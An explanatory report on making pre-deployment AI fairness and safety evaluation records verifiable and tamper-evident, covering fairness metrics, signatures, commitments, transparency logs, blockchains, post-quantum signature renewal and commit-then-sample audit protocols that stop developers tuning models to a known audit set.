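# Verifiable, tamper-evident records of AI fairness and safety evaluations before deployment

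## What an evaluation record contains and what it may be asked to prove

An evaluation record states who tested which AI model, when, on what data, with what code and settings, and with what result. Developers (the organisations that build or supply models) and outside evaluators write these records before release. Banks, hospitals, regulators and courts then rely on them, usually without being able to repeat the test. A record is tamper-evident if a reader can detect any later change to it, even if nothing prevented the change. It is verifiable to the extent that a reader can check it without taking the author's word.

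### A lender's test

Suppose a lender has built a model to approve or refuse loans. Before using it, the lender runs it on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. The model approves 520 people in group A and 470 in group B, so the approval rates are 0.52 and 0.47.

Statisticians call the gap between those rates the demographic parity difference. Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval and G for the applicant's group, and read P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) as the share of group A that the model approves:

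Demographic parity difference = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B) = 0.52 − 0.47 = 0.05

A value of zero means that both groups get loans at the same rate. The measure takes no account of who repays. A common alternative, the equal opportunity difference, compares only the people who deserved approval, here those who repaid (Y = 1):

Equal opportunity difference = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

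Suppose all 2,000 applicants had received loans under an older policy, and that 600 people in group A and 500 in group B repaid. If the model approves 480 of the 600 and 400 of the 500, the approval rate among people who repaid is 0.80 in both groups, and the equal opportunity difference is zero. The same decisions therefore show a gap on one measure and none on the other. The second measure is also harder to use in practice, because a lender knows who repaid only among people who received a loan.

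A complete record of this test would contain the exact version of the model, the audit set (the 2,000 cases on which the lender judged the model), and the code that produced and counted the decisions. It would also contain the settings, above all the cut-off score for approval, since moving the cut-off changes both rates. If the code sampled applicants or shuffled anything, the record would include the random seeds, which are the numbers that start a program's random choices. It would also give the score, its error margin, the evaluator's name and the date.

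The error margin, which people often leave out, is large here. If the applicants are a random sample, the standard error of the gap is √(0.52 × 0.48/1000 + 0.47 × 0.53/1000), or about 0.022. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 0.006 to 0.094, so the lender's measured gap of 0.05 is compatible with a true gap of almost zero or one nearly twice as large as measured.

A safety test of a language model needs a more detailed record. If an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot will help someone plan a cyberattack, the record has to include the prompts, the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's messages), any tools such as web search, how the answers were graded, and the number of attempts. The number of attempts can affect the result more than everything else on the list. A model that refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time looks safe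 if the evaluator asks once. If the evaluator asks 100 times, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Grading needs its own records, because the grader is now often another language model. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators disclose the grading model's version and prompt, and how far humans checked its verdicts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, gives similar advice in *Best Practice* (2026). Evaluators often adjust their prompts over several rounds to get the best performance out of a model, and the network also wants them to record what changed in each round, why, and how it affected the result. Without those notes, a reader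 can't tell a fair test from one that somebody tuned until it gave the desired score.

### Seven claims

People use a record like the lender's to support different claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another. Seven of these claims are worth distinguishing because each can be false even when the other six are true.

1. Integrity: nobody has changed the record since its author finished it. Suppose the lender's own analyst ran the test, and someone later replaces the analyst's name with that of an outside auditing firm. The score is still correct, and so is everything about the model. A regulator would care about the change all the same.
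2. Time: the record existed by a given date. The lender launches the model in March, gets a complaint in June, runs the test for the first time that month and writes "February" on the record. The test itself is honest work.
3. Computation: running the stated code on the stated model and audit set gives the stated score. A hurried analyst never runs anything and writes 0.05 because last year's model scored 0.05, when the test would have given 0.03. The true gap among all applicants may even happen to be 0.05, so the number could hold on new cases and still not come from this test.
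4. Model identity: users get the model that the evaluator tested. The lender tests one version, retrains it a month later on fresh repayment data, and runs real applicants through the retrained version under the old name.
5. Generalisation: the score holds on new cases of the same kind. The 2,000 applicants were a fair draw but an unlucky one, and among the next 100,000 similar applicants the gap is 0.09. Nobody did anything wrong.
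6. Validity: the score measures the fairness or safety that people have in mind. The approval rates differ by 0.05, exactly as recorded, and the model also charges group B two percentage points more interest. If the worry is what credit costs, the test missed it.
7. Completeness: the record leaves out no relevant result. The lender also compared applicants over 60 with younger ones, found a gap of 0.15, and filed only the comparison of A with B.

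Some of these failures tend to occur together. If the lender draws twenty audit sets and publishes only the smallest gap, completeness fails and generalisation probably does too, since the lowest of twenty noisy measurements is low partly by luck.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the fixed questions of a test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report* explains that the two need different error margins, and that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even a perfect proof of computation can establish only benchmark accuracy. In an example from ISED, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better.

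Validity also has a standard vocabulary, borrowed from psychology. A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is supposed to measure, and external validity if its results carry over to real conditions. External validity involves two of the seven claims. Whether results hold for new applicants similar to the old ones is a question of generalisation, while a test whose conditions look nothing like real lending has a validity problem.

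### Who needs the record, and who keeps secrets

A refused applicant wants to know whether the model treats people like them fairly, so model identity matters most to them, because a fair test of another version doesn't help them. A bank considering buying the model cares more about generalisation, because its own customers will be new cases. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* counts procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports, alongside technical staff. Regulators need to check completeness, because the lender chooses what to hand over. Time and integrity matter to a court, because it may review the case years later and needs to know what the lender knew and when.

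Publishing everything and letting anyone rerun the test would satisfy all of them, but developers have reasons not to. A model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, are often its most valuable part, and a rival who obtained them would have the model. A lender that published its model would also show applicants how to game it, and publishing the audit set would expose the finances of 2,000 real people.

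Evaluators also keep some material secret, for a different reason. Once test questions are public, they tend to end up in the training data of later models, which then score well on questions they have effectively seen, a problem known as contamination. ISED argues that only withholding a large proportion of a test set substantially reduces this risk, because developers can use released questions to generate similar ones for training. Some safety tests also contain material that nobody should publish, such as detailed answers about weapons or working methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. ISED proposes varying disclosure by audience, with governments and other trusted bodies seeing more than the public, and developers getting the details of their own model's weaknesses. The evaluation programme whose road map NIST (2026) published in July goes further, keeping the test data to itself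 and running volunteers' models on blind data in a closed environment.

The developer and the evaluator have reasonable grounds for keeping the model and the test questions secret, respectively. This makes it hard for everyone else to decide whether to believe the resulting score.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Three cryptographic tools do most of the basic work, and none of them requires the reader to see the secret.

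A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a widely used public procedure, computes a 256-bit hash from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash. If someone changes 0.05 to 0.03 in the lender's record, the new hash looks nothing like the old one, and no one knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. A regulator who noted the hash in March can therefore recompute it in September and compare the two to see whether the record has changed. But if the only copy of the hash is in the lender's own folder next to the record, whoever edits the record can replace the hash too.

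A digital signature ties the hash to a person or organisation. It takes four steps:

1. The signer creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other.
2. The signer computes the hash of the record.
3. The signer combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, and attaches it to the record.
4. Anyone else recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.

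The check fails if even one character of the record has changed or if someone made the signature without the private key.

The natural question is whose key it should be. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, argue that it can't be the author's, because an author with the key can sign any numbers at all. In their design an observer program watches the experiment run and builds a record R. The record contains hashes of the code, the configuration and the printed output, the reported scores, a fingerprint of the hardware, and measurements of how hard the machine worked. An independent service then signs it: σ = Sign(Hash(R)). The guarantee is that, for any attacker with realistic computing power who submits some record R* with a signature σ*,

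Pr[Verify(R*, σ*) = 1 and R* ≠ R] ≤ ε(signature) + ε(hash)

The chance that a record passes the check but differs from what the observer witnessed is at most the chance of forging a signature plus the chance of finding two files with the same hash, both of which are practically zero.

That is a strong guarantee of integrity, but it doesn't ensure that the observer's measurements are accurate. Keita and Homan concede that a tampered operating system could feed it false ones. The observer is also designed never to read the data, so that researchers with confidential datasets can use it. The lender's signed record therefore would not establish which 2,000 applicants the model assessed. The service logs every run under the observer, including failed ones, so a reader can see that a reported result was, say, one of fifteen, but it doesn't log runs that the author makes with the observer switched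 off.

A commitment, which is a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it, can close the gap about the data. To commit to its weights w, the lender picks a long random number r, computes c = Hash(w, r) and publishes c. Later it can show w and r to an inspector, who recomputes the hash to check that it matches. A good commitment hides the secret from anyone who has only c, and it binds the lender, who can't later find different weights that fit the same c. The random number stops outsiders from finding the secret by trying every possible value. If the secret were only the approval cut-off, a two-decimal number from 0.00 to 1.00, and the hash didn't include r, an outsider could hash all 101 possible values and see which one matched.

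An outside evaluator can also commit to a hidden audit set before seeing the model, and later prove to the developer or a court that nobody swapped in harder or easier cases. A commitment to the model itself fixes which model the lender tested, but someone still has to check that the same model handles real applications.

A signer can enter any date in a record before signing it, so proving the date requires someone else to have received the record's hash by then. Transparency logs and blockchains, both shared lists that are hard to rewrite, serve that purpose. Two more complex tools can verify computation on a secret model. Zero-knowledge proofs show that a committed model reached a score while revealing nothing else about it. Enclaves are sealed-off parts of a processor that can provide evidence of which software they run.

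### From model cards to current reporting

Systematic documentation of models is fairly recent. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a model and lists its intended uses and its test results broken down by group, such as sex or skin type. Early proposals followed to put such documentation on a distributed ledger so that developers could not quietly revise it. In 2020 *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, shifted attention from what developers should disclose to what outsiders can check. Statements of ethical principle were common by then, but most were impossible to test. The paper called for "verifiable claims" and mechanisms to support them, including third-party audits, audit trails and secure hardware.

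Ordinary reporting still falls short of even the model card. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,955 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and checked which details were reported with them. For most tests, the only required settings were the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. Even so, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one required field. Where developers and outside parties had reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside parties filled in 16.6% of the fields on average and the developers 0.0%.

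The 96.5% gap may be overstated, because the collection draws heavily on leaderboards and automatic converters and may count a setting as missing when it appears in a PDF appendix. This is unlikely to account for most of the gap.

Readers can seldom compare a result with another organisation's either, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Reuel and colleagues could compare different organisations' scores on the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. The threshold ignores sampling error, so some of those differences are probably noise. Others may come from unrecorded differences in set-up, and without the settings a reader usually cannot tell which.

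Official templates are improving on this but do not yet provide for signed results. The NIST draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) would require enough information to determine whether a given model is the one the document describes. Its default profile for models recommends reporting evaluation methods and results, and makes information about their reliability, such as confidence intervals, optional. There is also an optional field for a cryptographic signature on the model file but none for a signature on the scores, although developers may add fields.

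*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed vendor documentation as of May 2026 and found three companies selling access to models that offered customers an evaluation service: Amazon, OpenAI and Google. (OpenAI had scheduled its service to close at the end of November.) None of the three cryptographically signs the results either, so whoever holds a report can edit it. This finding doesn't cover the safety reports that developers publish about their own models.

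Lack of know-how can't be the explanation, because Anthropic and Google already sign pieces of their models' reasoning so that their systems can recognise those pieces when a customer sends them back. Ansari still classes cryptographically attestable evaluation results as needing further research, a category that implies a timeline of roughly five to ten years. That seems far too pessimistic for a plain signature on a results file, because Keita and Homan already run a public service that issues signed reports of experiments. The estimate is easier to accept for a result that comes with proof that a particular secret model produced it on a particular hidden audit set, when the company running the test has a motive to cheat.

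## Formal guarantees of logs and ledgers

A digital signature doesn't stop the lender from later replacing its own record with a newly signed version. To detect the replacement, someone outside the lender's control has to hold a cryptographic hash of the original. Logs and ledgers are ways to do this for many records at once.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The simplest log is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. For entries e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on:

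h₁ = Hash(e₁), and after that hᵢ = Hash(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

If the lender files 1,000 test records this way and a regulator saves the 32-byte hash h₁₀₀₀, the regulator can detect a later change to any of the records. For example, changing the third record changes h₃ and every hash after it, so h₁₀₀₀ no longer matches the saved copy.

Checking one lender's record is slow because a regulator has to recompute every hash from that record to the end of the log. In a log of a million entries, this takes half a million steps on average, and the regulator needs every later entry, some of which may belong to the lender's competitors.

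The cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised a structure, now called a Merkle tree, that avoids this. The log's operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, remains. Eight entries give eight hashes, then four, then two, then one. Real systems hash entries slightly differently from pairs, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry. A change to any entry still changes the root.

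An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is in the tree. If the lender's record is the last of eight entries, the operator supplies three hashes: a for the seventh entry, b for the fifth and sixth together, and c for the first four. The reader computes

Root = Hash(c, Hash(b, Hash(a, Hash(record))))

and compares the answer with the published root. To fake a proof for a record that isn't in the tree, the operator would need two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody can find in practice.

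Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 entries, which is 2²⁰, needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A log of two billion entries needs 31 hashes, which is under a kilobyte.

The operator also has to show, with a consistency proof, that today's log extends yesterday's with nothing removed or altered. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a log grows from 20 entries to 104. The proof takes six hashes, which cover entries 1–16, 17–20, 21–24, 25–32, 33–64 and 65–104. The reader combines the first two to recompute the old root and all six to recompute the new one. If both match, the first 20 entries are the same in both versions. The six hashes total 192 bytes, and the reader doesn't need to see any entries.

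### Rewriting and split views

Hashes don't expose tampering if one party keeps the log and nobody else keeps a copy of its root hash. The lender can change the third record and recompute every later hash to produce an internally consistent log. This takes an ordinary laptop about a second for a million entries.

Even if outsiders keep roots, the operator can show them different logs. The lender might show the regulator a version that includes the 0.15 gap between older and younger applicants, and leave the gap out of the version it shows to a bank that is thinking of buying the model. Each version passes every check. Engineers call this a split view, or equivocation. If the operator signs its roots, two different roots for a log of the same length are evidence against it, because nobody else could have signed them. The regulator and the bank have to compare their roots to discover the conflict.

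*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) lists three remedies: readers exchange the roots they have seen, the author registers each record with several logs, or the operator copies its roots to a public ledger. A fourth is to recruit witnesses. A witness is an independent party that stores only the last root it saw and never sees the entries. Whenever the log grows, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the new root only if the proof is valid.

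If readers accept a root only when at least k of n witnesses have signed it, an operator needs k signatures on each of two roots to maintain two versions of the log. Any two groups of k witnesses share at least 2k − n members, who would have to sign both versions, which an honest witness would never do. With five witnesses, the operator must therefore corrupt at least three if the threshold is four, but only one if the threshold is three. However, with a threshold of four, readers will stop accepting new roots if two witnesses go offline.

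A blockchain goes further: its participants agree on each new batch of entries before it counts. In a permissioned ledger, which admits only named organisations, they vote. Designs that tolerate cheating members rely on the same arithmetic as witnesses do. With four members and a threshold of three votes, any two majorities share two members, so a single cheat can't create a split. (Some permissioned designs tolerate only members that crash, so it is worth asking which kind is on offer.)

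A public blockchain can't give each participant one vote, because anyone can join and an attacker could invent a million participants. Bitcoin instead weights participants by computing power, and Ethereum by the money they have deposited. To rewrite Bitcoin's recent history, an attacker would need more computing power than all other participants combined.

### Logs and blockchains compared

| | Whom the reader trusts | Cost | Privacy | If the operator disappears |
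|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed file | The signer, not to replace or backdate it | Almost nothing | The signer chooses who sees it | Anyone with a copy and the public key can still check it |
| Witnessed transparency log | Enough witnesses not to collude with the operator | One operator's servers, plus very little per witness | Can hold hashes alone, but dates and numbers of entries show | Old proofs still work; new ones need somebody's copy of the log |
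| Permissioned ledger | Enough of the members, often more than two thirds | Every member runs a computer and signs up to common rules | Members can see entries, outsiders usually can't | The other members hold copies, unless the group dissolves |
| Public blockchain | Holders of most of the computing power or deposits | A fee per entry, which varies with demand | Public and permanent, so only hashes are safe | No single operator; it lasts as long as people run it |

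The table leaves out a problem that all four share. If the log or ledger holds only a hash and the lender deletes the record itself, the hash proves just that some file once existed, so someone besides the lender has to keep a copy.

The best evidence about running costs comes from the logs of website certificates. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, put the cost of its older logs at "approaching seven figures" a year, according to MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency*. MerkleMap disputes this, estimating that the same 14 to 20 terabytes a year would cost no more than $100,000 to $200,000 on Amazon's cloud, and under $20,000 on dedicated machines. A log of AI evaluations might take a few thousand entries a year, and would cost far less than either company's estimate.

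The operator of such a log can also shut it down. In May 2026, the certificate company DigiCert announced that it would switch off its 2024 and 2025 logs on 4 June (Roos, 2026). A public archive already held copies of all but one group of them, and an outside engineer asked the company to add the missing group. This is reassuring, but it depended on volunteers thinking to archive the logs. Certificates also expire quickly, whereas a lender may have to keep evaluation records for years.

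The case for a blockchain is strongest when several organisations need a shared record and none would let another keep it. Bore, Raman and colleagues (2018) built an early example at IBM for malaria research, described in *Promoting Distributed Trust in Machine Learning and Computational Simulation*. Health ministries and charities want to know whether bed nets or indoor spraying will do more good, but often lack the resources to rerun the simulations behind the advice. In the IBM system, each organisation could keep its own copy of the ledger. Before a result was added to the ledger, a group of peers recomputed it and endorsed it only if their answer matched within a set tolerance.

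Besides preserving a record, the recomputation is evidence that the stated model gave the stated result. A public blockchain can do something similar with a smart contract, a program that all the participating computers run. Researchers did this for a fairness evaluation on the Internet Computer. A public blockchain also protects outside evaluators from exclusion, because it accepts an entry from anyone who pays the fee, whereas a developer that runs the log itself can decline to add an unfavourable report.

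However, peers can recompute the results only if they can see the model, which the lender wants to keep secret. The IBM prototype was also less decentralised than its ledger, because it stored task files and results in IBM's own database service and relied on a trusted service to organise the validation.

The case for a witnessed log is that evaluation records don't need most of what a blockchain provides. Blockchains let everyone agree which of two payments counts when both spend the same coin. Two evaluations of the same model can both be recorded, even if they contradict each other, so readers only need to be sure that they are all looking at the same list. Witnesses can establish that by each checking a few hundred bytes. If one log's operator turns an evaluator away, the evaluator can register with another log.

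The second argument seems right for most evaluation records, provided that the witnesses are independent of the developer. Five witnesses paid by the lender would provide little assurance. If no credible witnesses are available, the operator can publish the log's root on a public blockchain once a day. Each entry covers every record in the log, costs one fee and reveals nothing about the contents.

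### Standards in late 2026

Certificate Transparency is the oldest and largest of these systems. A browser uses a web certificate to check that it has reached, for example, a real bank's site and not an impostor's. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and obtained a false one for Google's sites. Public logs make such certificates visible, and the major browsers now reject most certificates without evidence of logging. Five organisations record most of the world's certificates, in logs that often exceed two billion entries, according to Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs*. Some failures have forced operators to retire a log.

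The official specifications lag behind practice. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) formally replaced the original design, but it still has the status "Experimental", and operators have adopted a different design. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced that Let's Encrypt would shut down its logs of the original design in February 2026. Let's Encrypt now runs only "static" logs, which publish the tree as ordinary files that are easy to serve and copy.

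Certificate Transparency can't hold evaluation records, because it accepts only certificates. The general-purpose version is SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets most internet standards. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, published the architecture in June on the IETF's standards track. The format for the proofs came out the same month as a Proposed Standard, the first rung of that track. Applied to the lender, the procedure has four steps:

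1. The lender signs the evaluation record, or only its hash if the record is too large or too sensitive to send.
2. The operator of a transparency service checks the signature and any published rules for admission.
3. The operator adds the entry to an append-only log.
4. The operator returns a receipt, which is an inclusion proof with the operator's signature on the root.

The lender attaches the receipt to the record, and anyone with the operator's public key can check the two together offline, even if the operator has gone out of business. SCITT requires the operator to add the entry before issuing a receipt, whereas the original Certificate Transparency allowed logs to issue a signed promise to add the certificate soon. SCITT also requires that everyone with access sees the same sequence of entries, but each operator chooses how to ensure this and may use trusted hardware, cryptographic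 evidence or a consensus procedure like a blockchain's. An organisation can therefore adopt the standard without resolving the debate about blockchains.

In a separate effort, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its software for signing model files in April 2025. The software hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signer can use an ordinary key, or a service called Sigstore that ties the signature to an existing account and records it in a public transparency log.

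If the evaluation record contains the same hashes, a hospital that downloads the model can confirm that it has the version the evaluator tested. Customers who use the model over the internet and loan applicants who were refused can't make this comparison, because they don't have access to the files.

### How signatures age

A signature is good evidence only while nobody can forge it. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms but said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers as well. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, a change that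 had been several years off.

Outsiders have tried to work out what broke. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, read the US National Security Agency's warning from three days earlier and noted which methods it told operators to look for. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which underlie the widely used P-256 and Ed25519 signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure because the agency's older guidance already preferred larger keys, so the list might have looked the same without any new attack.

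If Valsorda is right, the new standards for logs are also affected. The worked examples in both SCITT documents use ES256, a signature method that normally runs on P-256. The examples are not requirements, and the format allows other methods, but people implementing the standards are likely to copy the examples.

An attacker who could derive the lender's private key from its public key could sign a new record in 2029 and date it 2026. The remedy is to renew the evidence before that becomes possible. A timestamping service signs a hash together with the current date. Let R be the record, σ the lender's original signature, T₁ the first timestamp and t₂ the date of renewal. The service then issues

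T₂ = Sign(Hash(R, σ, T₁), t₂)

using a newer signature method. A court in 2035 can accept σ if it still checks under the old method, T₂ checks under the new one, and t₂ falls before the date when anyone could have forged σ. When the newer method starts to look weak, the service repeats the step with a third. If the hash function itself is failing, the new timestamp has to cover a fresh hash of R and the earlier evidence, so someone must still have the files. A log makes renewal cheap because one new signature on the root covers every entry.

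The deadline is hard to know because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact timing of their discoveries, and they point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. A court may never learn when forgery first became possible, which is a good reason to renew now rather than wait for details.

The hashes are probably safe. SLH-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, relies entirely on hash functions and can use SHA-256, so a finding that does not affect SLH-DSA is unlikely to have broken SHA-256. A root that many people copied down in 2025 is still good evidence of what the log contained then, even if the signature on it can no longer be trusted. This is less reassuring for public blockchains. Ethereum's participants, for example, vote with signatures on BLS12-381, which belongs to a family of curves on the agency's list and which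 Valsorda counts among the 256-bit curves.

For new records, Valsorda recommends ML-DSA, another of NIST's post-quantum standards, with larger conventional keys as a stopgap where ML-DSA isn't available. The smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for the smallest signatures in current use, according to an IETF draft on web certificates. Signatures from five witnesses would take about 12 kilobytes instead of 320 bytes. This increase matters for browsers, which check certificates constantly, but is negligible for anyone filing a few evaluation records a month.

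Newer signature schemes can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack in July that significantly weakened HAWK, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no production system was affected. A lender that expects to defend a record in ten years could sign it with two schemes based on different mathematics, so a forger would have to break both.

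### Late, missing and false entries

A receipt shows that a record existed by the date of registration, so if the lender backdates its June test to February, the receipt will still carry a June date. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that readers can't assume entries appear in a log in the order people signed them. To show that it signed a record after a certain date, the lender can copy the log's latest root into the record before signing, since nobody could have known that root earlier. This doesn't show when the lender ran the test, because it could paste a fresh root into an old result.

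Logs are weaker on completeness. SCITT can't force anyone to register everything, and Birkholz and colleagues advise readers to reject statements that come without a receipt. That discourages unlogged claims but does nothing about unlogged failures. Kamimura proposes a partial answer, designed for chatbots that refuse harmful requests. The system logs each request before any safety check and logs the outcome afterwards, and every request must have exactly one outcome:

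Requests = refusals + generated answers + errors

Evaluators could adapt this by registering each test before it runs, so that a missing result would be noticeable. Kamimura acknowledges that the method in his draft can't detect events that nobody logged. The draft expired in August 2026 without becoming a standard.

A log also protects a result only after it is registered. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists as one threat to an AI evaluation an insider who alters the score after the model produces it and before anyone records it. The log then protects the altered score just as it would a real one. Birkholz and colleagues write that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer", meaning whoever signed it.

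An analyst at a lender who recorded a result of 0.05 without running the test could still get a valid receipt, five valid witness signatures and a valid post-quantum timestamp. A court in 2035 could be certain that the lender filed 0.05 in March 2026 and that nobody had changed the figure since, but it would still need other evidence that anyone had run the test.

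## Formal guarantees about a model's behaviour on new cases

Suppose the lender now proves that it ran the test by publishing a commitment to its model and a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced the recorded score on the 2,000 applicants in the audit set. This settles the claim of computation, because nobody can in practice produce such a proof for a false score. But the proof covers only the applicants in the audit set, which doesn't include next month's applicants.

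### Passing one test and passing the next

Let h be the model, S the audit set, and D the population that applicants come from. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, write the outcome of an audit as a function f, which equals 1 for a pass. If the auditor allows an error rate of at most t, then

f(h, S) = 1 if h gets at most a share t of the cases in S wrong

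What people usually want to know concerns audit sets that nobody has drawn yet:

F(h) = 1 if Pr[f(h, S′) = 1] > p, where S′ is a new audit set drawn at random from D

Here p is a probability the auditor chooses, such as 0.95. A model satisfies f if it passes on one particular list of cases, and F if it would pass on nearly any randomly drawn list.

A proof system is sound if a cheating developer has practically no chance of proving a false statement. In these audits, the statement is about the model's score on the test cases S, so soundness only rules out a false score on S. A developer who knows S while building the model can make it do well on those cases and badly on all others, and the proof of its high score would still be valid.

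Luck and colleagues showed that this gap can be very large. Their main experiments used decision trees, which reach an answer through a chain of simple questions, and six public datasets common in fairness research. In one case a model scored over 99% on the audit set but under 30% on fresh cases from the same population, where random guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%. On three of the datasets they also built models with a demographic parity difference close to 0 on the audit set and close to 1 on fresh cases, where 1 means that the model approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

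A further proof that the developer had followed the training procedure correctly would not have exposed these models. Two standard statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data did not flag them either. The evidence is weaker for neural networks, which averaged 89% on the audit set and 70% on held-out cases over ten runs on employment data. The study did not test large language models.

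The team also reviewed nine published schemes for proving a model's accuracy, fairness or privacy without revealing the model, and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six let the developer choose the data behind the result. Nicolas Papernot, one of the study's authors, co-wrote two of those. The other three don't specify when the developer first sees the audit set, and their designers suggest using public datasets, which a developer can study in advance.

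Three of the nine schemes were not vulnerable. One already makes the developer commit to its model before the customer reveals the test. Another can fall back on checking the queries that real customers send, and the third issues a separate fairness certificate for each customer's case. Even these prove results only for the cases they examine. Luck and colleagues stress that they do not claim to have broken the earlier cryptographic work on a technical level. One of the nine schemes uses no cryptography to prove that the model gave the reported answers, so a developer could alter them. Three of the vulnerable schemes could be fixed with little more than a change in the order of their steps.

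### Commit, sample, prove

Their remedy has four steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment c to its model h.
2. The auditor then draws n fresh cases independently from D and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the model fixed by c meets the pass mark on those cases.
4. The auditor accepts the model if the proof checks.

The order matters because it makes the cases independent of the model. Once c fixes h, the model gets each new case wrong with a probability equal to its true error rate, independently of the other cases, so ordinary statistics apply. If the developer sees the cases before c fixes h, the cases are no longer independent of h, and the calculation fails however large n is.

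The accompanying theorem needs a slightly weaker target than F, written F̃, because no finite sample can separate a model just inside the limit from one just outside it. Suppose that, for every possible model,

Pr[f(h, S) ≠ 1] ≤ α whenever F(h) = 1

Pr[f(h, S) = 1] ≤ β whenever F̃(h) ≠ 1

so that good models rarely fail and bad ones rarely pass. Suppose also that the commitment is binding and that the proof system is sound except with probability κ. Then a good model passes with probability at least 1 − α, and a developer whose committed model misses even the weaker target passes with probability of at most about β + κ. With a good modern proof system κ is negligible, so β, the sampling error, is what matters. If in addition the commitment hides the model, the proof is zero-knowledge and α is negligible, the auditor learns nothing about the model beyond the fact that it meets the target.

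For error rates, F requires a true rate of at most t, F̃ requires at most t + 2δ, and the auditor sets the pass mark at t + δ. Luck and colleagues show that α and β are then both at most 2exp(−2nδ²). With a limit of 10%, 10,000 cases and δ = 0.02, the pass mark is 12%. A model whose true error rate is 10% or less has less than one chance in a thousand of failing, and the same bound applies to the chance that a model above 14% passes. The theorem gives no guarantee for models with true error rates between 10% and 14%.

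The theorem also assumes that the auditor follows the procedure. If the auditor shows the lender the cases early, the guarantee no longer holds, and no one can tell from the proof. A receipt from a transparency log can show when the lender registered c, but not whether the lender had already seen the cases.

The commitment is also needed after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much a company could worsen its model if the deployed version only had to repeat the audited answers. Let N be the number of decisions the company would reverse to make the gap as wide as possible, B the number the auditor checks, and s the size of the larger group. The company can always widen the gap by at least (N − B)/s.

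In the lender's data, the widest gap would come from approving the 480 people refused in group A and refusing the 470 approved in group B, so N is 950. If a regulator checked the best possible choice of 500 from the 2,000 decisions, the gap could still grow by (950 − 500)/1,000 = 0.45, from 0.05 to 0.50. This worst case assumes the company can deploy any model. With the logistic regressions and neural networks in the team's experiments, the gap changed less than the formula allows. A binding commitment prevents the company from switching models, provided someone checks that live decisions come from the committed model.

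### How many fresh cases

The calculations rest on Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963 that limits how far an average of independent cases is likely to stray from the true value. If a model's true error rate exceeds the pass mark by 0.05, then

Pr[pass] ≤ exp(−2n × 0.05²) = exp(−2n × 0.0025)

This is about 5% for 600 cases and 0.7% for 1,000. Luck and colleagues' version has an extra factor of 2 because it covers errors in both directions.

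These figures are upper bounds that hold for any true error rate, and the actual risk is often much lower. If the pass mark is 10% and the true error rate is 15%, the actual chance of passing with 600 cases is about 0.02%. Because the guarantee makes no assumptions about the model, it requires a larger sample than most audits need.

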